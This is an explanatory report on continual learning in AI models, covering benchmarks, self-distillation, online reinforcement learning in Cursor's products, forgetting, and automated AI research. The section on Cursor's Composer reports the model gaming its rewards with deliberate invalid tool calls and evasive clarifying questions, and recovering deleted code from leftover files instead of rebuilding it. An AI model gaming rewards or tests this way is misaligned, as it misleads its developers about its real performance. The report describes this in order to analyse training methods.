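GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people did. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions even after models could finish the games. Its human players were about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and they had no scratch pad. The model cost about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for a person.

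This is strong evidence that a model can explore an unfamiliar environment, work out what counts as success and learn quickly within its context, all of which Amodei's case depends on. But the games last minutes, and their rules never change. They also combine ideas that every model already has, so they don't test Byrnes's claim about long chains of new concepts. ARC Prize itself says that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world and that GPT-6 Astra is not AGI.

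Practice on similar games may also have helped. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours while solving an older ARC puzzle, although nobody had told it what the numbers meant. The foundation took this as a sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. It keeps most of the ARC-AGI-3 games private and makes them different from the public ones, but a company could still build thousands of its own in the same style. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. A system built for these games can therefore do well without being a general learner.

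### Getting better over a series of tasks

An employee has to carry lessons from one task to the next, and keep them when conditions change. Continual Learning Bench, which Parth Asawa created with Snorkel AI and university researchers, tests whether models can do this with six series of related tasks. They range from forecasting furniture sales to playing poker against an opponent with predictable weaknesses. Experts checked that each series was realistic and contained something a model could learn but couldn't already know.

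In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The table and column names are obscure. For example, the column "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory searches per question, and its reward is the share of those searches it doesn't use, so remembering how the database works raises its reward. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

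A strong model might do well at all this without learning anything. The researchers therefore run every system twice, once with its history and once starting fresh on each problem. If $\bar r_{\text{history}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{fresh}}$ are its average rewards and $r_{\max}$ is the highest average possible, its gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{history}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

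Suppose the maximum is 100%, and an agent saves 20% of its searches when it starts fresh and 40% when it keeps its history. It has gained 20 of a possible 80 points, so its gain is 25%. The best system achieved about the same gain across the six series.

| Model | How it keeps its experience | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
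| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which condenses long histories | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves relevant ones | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which keeps a playbook and updates it after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |

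Keeping the whole history worked at least as well as most of the systems designed to manage memory. The exception is Mem0, which matched it in the paper and scored slightly higher on Snorkel AI's leaderboard in November (22.4% compared with 18.9%). The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the top systems could easily change. Notes did worse than the full history with both models, as they did in ARC-AGI-3.

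Some systems formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong, while others made the opposite mistake of reading too much into the latest result. With its full history, GPT-5.4 adapted to each new set of conditions but carried over almost nothing useful from the previous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes retained the most across such changes but was slower to take in anything new. A new employee makes both mistakes too, but a manager would expect fewer of them over six months.

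Results also varied a lot between tasks. The top system clearly learned in sales forecasting and in mapping radio transmitters from repeated scans, but it learned very little from working through 19 issues in the same codebase. That low gain may fit Amodei's argument, even though programming was his best example. He argued that a model can read the code whenever it needs to, and if so, past experience with a codebase has less to add.

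Nobody has published how well people do on these tasks, and a person might not get near 100% either, so a gain of 25% may not be as poor as it sounds. Snorkel AI is working on a human baseline for some of the tasks. The models tested are also out of date. In late November the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems as the original paper, and the newest models they used came out in April. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current models would do better, but the leaderboard has no score for it.

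*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes that a model writes after seeing all its experience at once with notes that it revises batch by batch, as an agent at work would have to. As the title indicates, the repeated revision introduces errors. An agent that rewrites its notes after every episode could gradually corrupt lessons that it first recorded correctly.

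Newer tests cover more kinds of work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, by Shu and colleagues, which gives agents controlled series of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test what they remember and whether they can combine lessons from different tasks. The paper also presents its own similar test for machine learning research, in which an agent has to form ideas, run experiments and choose a final model within a fixed budget. This test measures whether earlier projects change where the agent starts, what it tries and how well it does.

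The longest series in Continual Learning Bench has 120 problems, far fewer than an employee meets in six months. Every system in its first round of tests stored its experience as text, so the results can't show whether changing the weights would have worked better.

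## Methods for putting experience back into the weights

A model that stored its experience in its weights wouldn't have to reread its notes every day or keep six months of work in its context. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that AI companies are wasting their best material for training such a model. He estimates that 30–50% of a company's compute goes to serving customers. That work does almost nothing to improve the model, although real use would reveal what organisations need and which mistakes the model tends to make. The hard part is finding a training method that can use a week of work to make the model better at its job.

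### Why training on the transcript fails

The obvious method is to save the record of each session and train the model to predict it, as in pretraining. Suppose the podcast agent's day comes to 30,000 tokens, mostly file listings, error messages and the agent's own drafts. Patel's comment that a clip starts too slowly takes up 40 of those tokens, or about 0.1% of what the model learns to predict. Training on the comment teaches the model to predict Patel's complaint rather than to make clips that start faster. The record also contains the slow clip, so training on it makes the model more likely to produce another.

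Patel himself objects that people don't get better at a job by memorising every detail of each day. They keep a handful of lessons and forget most of the rest, and he thinks this compression helps them generalise.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* that training a model to predict text can be a poor way to teach it even simple facts. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after a 7-billion-weight model's training data ended. They then trained the model to predict the articles and asked it questions about them. The trained model got every detail right in 9% of its answers, compared with 91% for the original model with the relevant article in its context. So the model could understand the articles, but training it to predict their text didn't let it reliably recall the facts.

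### On-policy self-distillation

A model that does better with extra context, such as an article, can act as its own teacher. On-policy self-distillation trains the model to behave without that context as it would have behaved with it.

1. The developer takes a request $x$, such as a caption for a new clip, and some earlier experience $c$, such as the session in which Patel explained what he likes.
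2. The model attempts the request without seeing $c$. In this role it is the student, and its attempt is $y$.
3. A copy of the same model, the teacher, reads $c$, the request and the student's attempt. At each position in the attempt, it gives the probabilities it would have assigned to every possible next token.
4. Training shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In the notation of *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026), the teacher's probabilities at token $t$ are $q_t = \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})$ and the student's are $p_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$. Averaged over the tokens of each attempt, the loss is

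$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)\right], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the teacher's and student's output distributions match, and it grows as they differ more. The bar over $\theta$ means that the update holds the teacher fixed and changes only the student.

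Say Patel asked in the earlier session for captions that open with the guest's claim instead of an introduction. For simplicity, treat that choice as a single token. The student would start with an introduction 80% of the time and a claim 20% of the time. The teacher, having read Patel's request, would do so 10% and 90% of the time. The divergence at that point is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} \approx 1.15.$$

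A few words later, the caption gives the guest's first name, and both teacher and student are almost certain of the surname. The divergence is close to zero, so training changes very little there. Most of the update goes to the choices that Patel's request affects, whereas training on the transcript spreads it over everything that happened that day.

"On-policy" means that the student generates the attempts. In the older method, the teacher generates them and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each step. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives losses for both methods that differ only in which model generates the text. This difference matters because a student trained only on the teacher's good openings hasn't learned how to continue after a bad one of its own. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tried two ways of learning from teacher-generated text, and both worked less well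 than learning from the student's own attempts.

Self-distillation needs no outside score. It relies on the model itself, which can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can write one unaided, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026). Unlike GRPO, it also needs only one attempt per request and gives the model feedback on every token. This makes it better suited than GRPO to work that nobody can score or replay.

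It still has trouble with long tasks. Once the student makes a serious mistake, the teacher has to judge an attempt it would never have made itself, and its advice about the remaining steps may be of little use. Patel mentions a possible fix, trajectory-refined distillation, in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards.

### What the teacher has to know

Self-distillation assumes that the model has already learned the lesson in its context. If reading $c$ doesn't change the teacher's output, the student already matches the teacher and training doesn't change the weights. If Byrnes is right that a model can't understand linear algebra from textbooks in its context, self-distillation can't put that understanding into the weights either.

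Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested the assumption on the task of choosing the right software tool for a request. The model succeeded 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time as the teacher, after seeing an expert's answer. They also read 50 of the teacher's chains of reasoning and found them all sound, so it wasn't merely copying the answer. But the teacher had a correct answer to each request it judged, whereas a week of office work contains guesses, contradictory comments and unnoticed mistakes.

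With self-distillation, the model answered 89% of the disaster questions with every detail right, nearly as many as when it could read the article. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reached 80%. The difference was larger on questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, with scores of 98% and 80%. The team also used self-distillation to teach one model three skills in turn. It kept the earlier skills, while a model fine-tuned on example answers lost much of each skill once it started the next.

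Self-distillation's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning depended on model size. On science questions, it did worse with a model of 3 billion weights, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. We would expect this if larger models learn more from their context, and it suggests the method may work better still for leading models. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. The student also copied some of the teacher's phrasing, such as starting answers with "Based on the text" when there was no text.

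These experiments all used clean demonstrations or articles. A podcast company would need a model that learns from noisy examples and user conversations, which the team leaves to future work. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* reports, encouragingly, that the extra context doesn't have to be checked. But some systems in Continual Learning Bench formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. If a developer distilled that belief into the weights, deleting a note would no longer remove it.

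### What products already do

Cursor Tab, the edit-suggestion tool, learns from its users' reactions through reinforcement learning, not self-distillation. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

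$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when that suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depends on the size of the edit and on whether the suggestion leads to others.

About 25 to 33 million requests arrive during each round of training. A firm whose programmers made 40,000 requests a day would need around two years to produce as many. If its programmers disagreed with everyone else about what makes a good edit, the shared model would reflect the other users' preferences.

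In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its agent for larger programming jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the result and releases it. In a controlled comparison, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to survive in the user's code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send an unhappy follow-up. These gains are modest for so much data, though small gains several times a day could add up.

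Composer also learned to game the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model began making invalid calls on tasks it expected to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the rewards. A small company training its own agent would have to find such habits with much less data.

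Cursor has since used self-distillation to train a product. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and continues. One mistake among hundreds of steps barely affects the final score, so Cursor inserts a hint listing the available tools just before the mistake. It uses the model with the hint as the teacher and trains the model without the hint to match it on that step alone. Cursor did this before release and wrote the hints to correct general faults, such as poor style or confusing explanations, rather than to learn from customers. The same method could presumably use a customer's comments as hints.

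In March, Cursor was exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) said the deal would give it more compute and let it offer stronger models at lower cost. Patel wrote in June that he hadn't seen any product whose weights learned different things for different users. He blames this on the shortage of data at each workplace.

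Safety is another reason for caution. Transformer points out that if user feedback changed a chatbot's weights, malicious users could teach it to be racist. Keeping separate weights for each customer would contain the damage. But for now, according to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a deployed system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

### Experiments with learning after release

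Researchers have had more success in controlled tests. TTC-RL, a method from October 2025, trains a model for its current task. An agent picks the most relevant problems from a large pool of existing training data, and the model practises on them with reinforcement learning. After this training, an 8-billion-weight model solved about 1.8 times as many 2025 AIME problems in one attempt as before, and its score on CodeElo, a programming test, rose by a factor of 2.1. With eight attempts per problem, the share of AIME problems it solved rose from 40% to 62%.

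In TTC-RL, the model chooses its own exercises from an existing collection, somewhat like a student preparing for an exam. No such collection exists for a small firm's internal practices, so TTC-RL is better suited to improving a common skill when a customer needs it than to learning from what happens at work.

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) came closer to on-the-job learning by showing a model each scenario only once, which ruled out GRPO. Their model, also with 8 billion weights, had to follow a set of complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The team ran 100 scenarios in five batches of 20 and stored each attempt so that training could reuse it many times. Training changed only a small set of extra weights (a LoRA), and the team put the updated model straight back into use.

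| How the model learned | Success on batches not yet seen | Points lost on earlier batches | Final success on all batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation from feedback (SDPO) | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

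The model learned far more from the same experience through self-distillation than through the other methods, and one workplace could supply 100 scenarios. This is some of the best evidence against Patel's claim that updating the weights takes too much data to be useful in a single job. But the model learned only one skill, and a program checked whether it had followed the rules. The comparison with in-context learning is also weak evidence about the strongest models, since this small model got no benefit from examples in its context, and newer models learn much better that way. Fallah and colleagues hope to replace the checker with signals from the environment.

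*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), a broader comparison, tested eight methods on one model with 8 billion weights. No method handled every kind of change in the tests.

In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, and then to do biology tasks. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all the gain during the biology stage. Only a form of self-distillation ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

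Another test used facts that changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. The model had to learn the new facts without damaging its knowledge of unchanged ones. With GEPA, the model learned the most new facts, but its knowledge of some unchanged facts got worse. Self-distillation did worse, and the model's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO was the best of the methods that change the weights, averaging 1.6 points above the untrained model on new facts.

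In the third test, the model had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. The feedback was mostly noise, and GRPO got worse because it reinforced predictions that were right by chance. Self-distillation eventually predicted later years with about 62% accuracy, but by then hardly any later years were left to test, so that figure is weak evidence.

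These results count less against self-distillation than they seem to. The version in this comparison used the previous stage's model as the teacher and gave it no new information in its context. Such a teacher pulls the student back towards the old facts, so it is unsurprising that the student struggled with changed ones. In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' disaster test, the teacher could use the new information, and the student learned it well.

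In the comparison's last test, agents carried out chains of dependent steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A written playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on records of a stronger agent's successes, rather than on its own experience, raised its success from zero to 40%. On ten-step chains, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

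*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* cites recent research to argue that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume, if the methods scale. The experiments so far make that plausible, but they used small models and at most a few thousand examples, so nobody knows whether the gains would last through hundreds of updates to a leading model.

### Forgetting

Each of hundreds of updates could also make a model lose some of its earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that did equally well on a new task and found that those trained with reinforcement learning kept far more of their earlier abilities than those trained to imitate examples. Models forgot more the further their behaviour on the new task moved from the original model's, as measured by the KL divergence.

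A small example shows why reinforcement learning and imitation differ. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method A 10% of the time, correctly by method B 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Of all the models that are always right, the one closest to the original keeps A and B in proportion, using A about 91% of the time and B about 9%. Its divergence from the original is $\ln(1/0.11) \approx 2.2$. If a teacher's examples all use method B, imitation pushes the model towards always using B, which gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$. Reinforcement learning tends towards the closer solution because it strengthens what the model already does when it succeeds.

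Self-distillation has a similar advantage, since its target is closer to the original model. In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' tool test, the teacher that self-distillation trains the model to match had a divergence of 0.68 from the original, compared with 1.26 for the model trained on expert answers.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found that this protection has limits. They trained models that handle both images and text on a varied series of recent reasoning tasks, and standard reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. They blame the penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour, which is measured only on the current task. A model can stay close to its earlier behaviour on biology questions while drifting far from it on finance questions it no longer sees. Their remedy limits changes to the weights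 that mattered for earlier tasks, and it reduced forgetting without storing the old data.

The two findings are compatible, since a model trained with reinforcement learning can forget less than one trained by imitation and still forget too much. Forgetting probably also depends on how similar the tasks are. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another using GRPO and a LoRA, with no special protection against forgetting. On one set of tasks, average success rose by 24.3 points to 81.2%, and forgetting was 0.3 points, within the margin of error. Forgetting increased significantly when they removed the large pretrained model, the LoRA or the reinforcement learning. But all the tasks used the same cameras and arm movements. An office worker's mix of contracts, spreadsheets and difficult phone calls is more like the varied series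 of tasks on which Luo and colleagues' models forgot.

### Practice in a simulation the model builds

One week at a firm gives a model very little to learn from, however good the weight update is. Patel suggests that the model could learn more from that week by building a simulation of the job and practising in it, which he calls "dreaming". An agent would use a huge amount of compute to write practice environments based on a long session and train its weights in them, instead of condensing the session into a summary. If this worked, he says, it would be a new way to turn compute into ability, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

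His precedent is EfficientZero. Like its successor, EfficientZero V2, it trains in its own learned model of an Atari game, simulating dozens of continuations for every real move.

Atari games make it unusually easy to learn a model that an agent can practise in. Every move produces a new screen, which immediately shows whether the model's prediction was right, and two hours of play provide many thousands of these checks. A podcast may release only one episode a week, so an agent would have far fewer chances to check its predictions about listeners. A simulated audience built from so little feedback would be wrong in many ways, and practising on it would teach the agent to please listeners unlike the real ones.

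Cursor met the same problem, even with a much better supply of data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that simulating a programmer's computer is far easier than simulating the programmer, and this is one reason they train on real users. The computer's side of dreaming already works fairly well. To make practice tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent remove a feature from a working program, then had the model rebuild it and pass the original tests. The model sometimes recovered the deleted code from traces in leftover files instead of rebuilding the feature itself, so even these tasks needed monitoring.

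### Sutton and Javed's alternative

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, with as little human-made training material as possible. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says the term "continual learning" is odd because all learning used to be continual. He finds it stranger that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system whose weights never change.

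Their main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. No amount of training before release can replace this adjustment, because nobody can know in advance which part of the world the agent will be in.

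They object to synthetic data, meaning training material that a program generates, for the same reason. Sutton calls it "a big mistake" because a small program can only describe a small world. Javed adds that people still have to decide which data is good. His example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Engineers would have to work out how such flight works before they could generate data to teach it, but not if the drone learned from its own flights.

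The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators, compare them with real roads and keep correcting them. He accepts simulation but wants the agent to build its own simulator and correct it from experience. This is close to Patel's idea of dreaming, and EfficientZero already does it for Atari games.

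Sutton and Patel disagree about where to start. Patel would take a language model with broad knowledge from human text and improve it on the job. Sutton accepts that prior knowledge is useful, but he thinks that in practice researchers who rely on human knowledge neglect learning. He sees the internet as a finite supply of data that helped language models at first but will eventually hold them back. He says that once one agent has learned something, developers can copy it and let each copy keep learning, so new agents don't have to start from scratch.

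The practical difficulty is getting the first agent that far. People struggled with Dubey and colleagues' platform game when its visual cues were hidden. An agent without any prior knowledge would struggle in the same way at the start of every office job, whereas a language model can begin useful work on its first day.

Oak Lab is aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using ideas from continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop. The algorithm keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units so that the network doesn't gradually lose its ability to learn. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which the network loses what it has already learned, and an agent that works at one firm for years would need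 to avoid both.

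## Whether automated AI researchers could supply the missing way of learning

Sutton and Javed are looking for a better way for machines to learn. Many people who expect AGI soon think AI will do this research. Companies would keep training models on checkable tasks until the models could do AI research, then run huge numbers of copies to work out how a machine can learn efficiently from experience. If this works, it would resolve Patel's dilemma, because today's training would be worth paying for and AGI could be near even though no current model learns like a person.

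In a comment reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Daniel Kokotajlo used this argument to explain why his dates were earlier than Patel's. Both men expected very capable agents in about 2028. Patel expected AI that learns on the job as well as people do to take until 2032. Kokotajlo expected automated research to produce it within the same year as the agents, which would require research to run roughly four times as fast as usual.

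The plan works only if all of these are true:

- A model can be a good AI researcher without learning the way people do.
- It can find out cheaply whether one learning method is better than another.
- A better method exists, and companies can afford to run it.

The brain is good evidence that a better method exists, and the size of the human genome, about 750 megabytes, limits how complicated the brain's design can be. It is unknown whether the method would run well on AI chips. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps $3\times10^{23}$ operations of computation and expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ before long. A run that large would cover about 3,300 lifetimes, so a machine that used data and computation as efficiently as people do would very quickly surpass them.

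### Patel's objections

In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume. He couldn't see how a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century, however many copies a company ran.

But designing an ability doesn't require having it. Programmers built chess engines they had no hope of beating. Evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything, although it needed an enormous number of trials. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that when AI first matches people at AI research, its greater numbers and faster thinking will make up for weaker generalisation and sample efficiency. It calls this weakness a "paradigm tax".

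Patel's objection is stronger if researchers also learn on the job. Someone who has watched hundreds of training runs fail learns to tell which odd results are bugs and which are worth a month's work. A reader who discussed the question with Greenblatt in 2025 argued that an automated researcher would need its weights updated throughout deployment because most research builds on earlier successes and failures.

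Greenblatt expects AI research to be automated before AI matches the best people at learning on the job, because developers can make up for slow learning with extra data and compute. This is plausible for AI research because most of the work is done on computers and companies have detailed records of it. By November 2026, Patel had largely come to agree that automated researchers could help AI reach that level sooner.

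Patel's other objection was that companies wouldn't teach models to make slides if they expected an automated researcher soon. One answer is that slides bring in money. Another is in his later essay on data for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he says companies want to automate both office work and AI research. They can teach common office tasks directly, even if inefficiently. For jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems, they plan to automate research first and have the automated researchers fix models' poor sample efficiency. A company following this plan would buy slide-making and research tasks at the same time.

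### How well models choose experiments

Researchers need to judge which experiments are worth running, as well as program well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that judgment separately from programming skill. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, but it couldn't run experiment code. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran each experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported back. Human experts used the same agent, so neither people nor models gained from being better programmers.

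The eight tasks cover work such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that companies can't train on them, but they published a similar, unused task. In it, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error, with every language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu.

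Each attempt stopped after 40 hours of chip time or five days, whichever came first. At least two of the 24 experts tried each task, and the best expert attempt was the baseline for the models. If that attempt took 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is $40/20 = 2$. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3 across the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

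This is strong evidence that a model can do part of a researcher's job without learning as people do. Opus 5.5 had to learn from its own experiments, and it did so with fixed weights. But five days is short compared with a research programme, and a model that does better on this test wouldn't necessarily discover a new way of learning.

The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up. Reaching an expert's result with less compute is valuable, but a new learning method would have to go beyond what experts have found, so the slower trend is probably the better guide to whether these models could find one.

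Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature. None contained a new structural component, and most submissions from the more efficient runs combined known techniques. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, in which case the test can't show whether models can.

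The tasks also give unusually quick and reliable feedback. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, and the score a researcher sees is a good guide to the final one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in versions of four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant. The human experts didn't try the harder versions, so their performance might have fallen as much.

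Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance between runs, then ignored gains smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. This is another example of the problem of judging one's own results, and it would matter more in research where a misleading result can waste months.

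TasteVal does not test whether models can choose a problem. A separate Anthropic benchmark comes closer to testing this, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research that experienced researchers have compared. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. If experts disagree this often about which project is better, it will be hard to use an answer key to train models to choose well.

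### From better engineering to new ideas

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that AI can get a long way without much originality. In May 2026 Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, gave a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He based this on public evidence, including these results:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
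|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-Bench) | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Reproducing research from its published code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

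A person would need four to eight hours to make the training in the last row four times as fast. Models were further behind people at fine-tuning other models. On PostTrainBench, models tuned by the best AI systems scored 25–28%, while versions of the same models tuned by their human developers scored 51%.

Clark concedes that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas. He thinks it may not have to, because ideas on the scale of the transformer are rare and AI research mostly consists of making a working system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

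That supports his forecast more than it supports the reply to Patel, because a human-like way of learning might be one of those rare ideas. A model could build a successor that programs and reasons better and costs less, but still needs a million examples where a person needs ten. The mathematics results since May are better evidence of originality than anything Clark could cite, though mathematicians have proof checkers and nobody has an equivalent for testing ideas about learning.

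*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares a research agent to a robot picking apples. The robot takes every apple up to a certain height, including some that people have missed, but can't reach the higher ones. More robots of the same height pick faster but reach no higher, so the benefits of adding them diminish sharply. A later AI model may be able to reach higher apples.

Nobody knows how hard the missing method will be to find, but parts of it may be quite easy. In the CLaaS experiment, a known technique, self-distillation, greatly improved a small model after only 100 scenarios. Automated researchers could try thousands of variations on it without needing a new idea on the scale of the transformer.

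### What faster research has achieved so far

Anthropic's research already seems to be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

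Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to learning from messy experience. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, is more alarmed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

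Research also needs computers to run the experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of progress $P$ depends on research labour $L$, human or AI, and research compute $C$:

$$P \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}.$$

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

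By the same formula, Kokotajlo's fourfold speed-up with no extra compute would require labour to grow by a factor of $4^{1/0.55}$, or about 12. That isn't much for a company that can copy its researchers. Choosing experiments better also helps, because the company gets more research out of the same chips. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 applied to all of a company's research compute, progress would be about 45% faster. This reasoning depends on the formula holding far outside the conditions anyone has observed, and on faster progress on familiar measures bringing the missing method closer.

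### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that any speed-up in research would be enough. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but argues that automated researchers shut inside a data centre couldn't produce a system that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects the isolated researchers to improve their test scores and mistake this for progress towards superintelligence.

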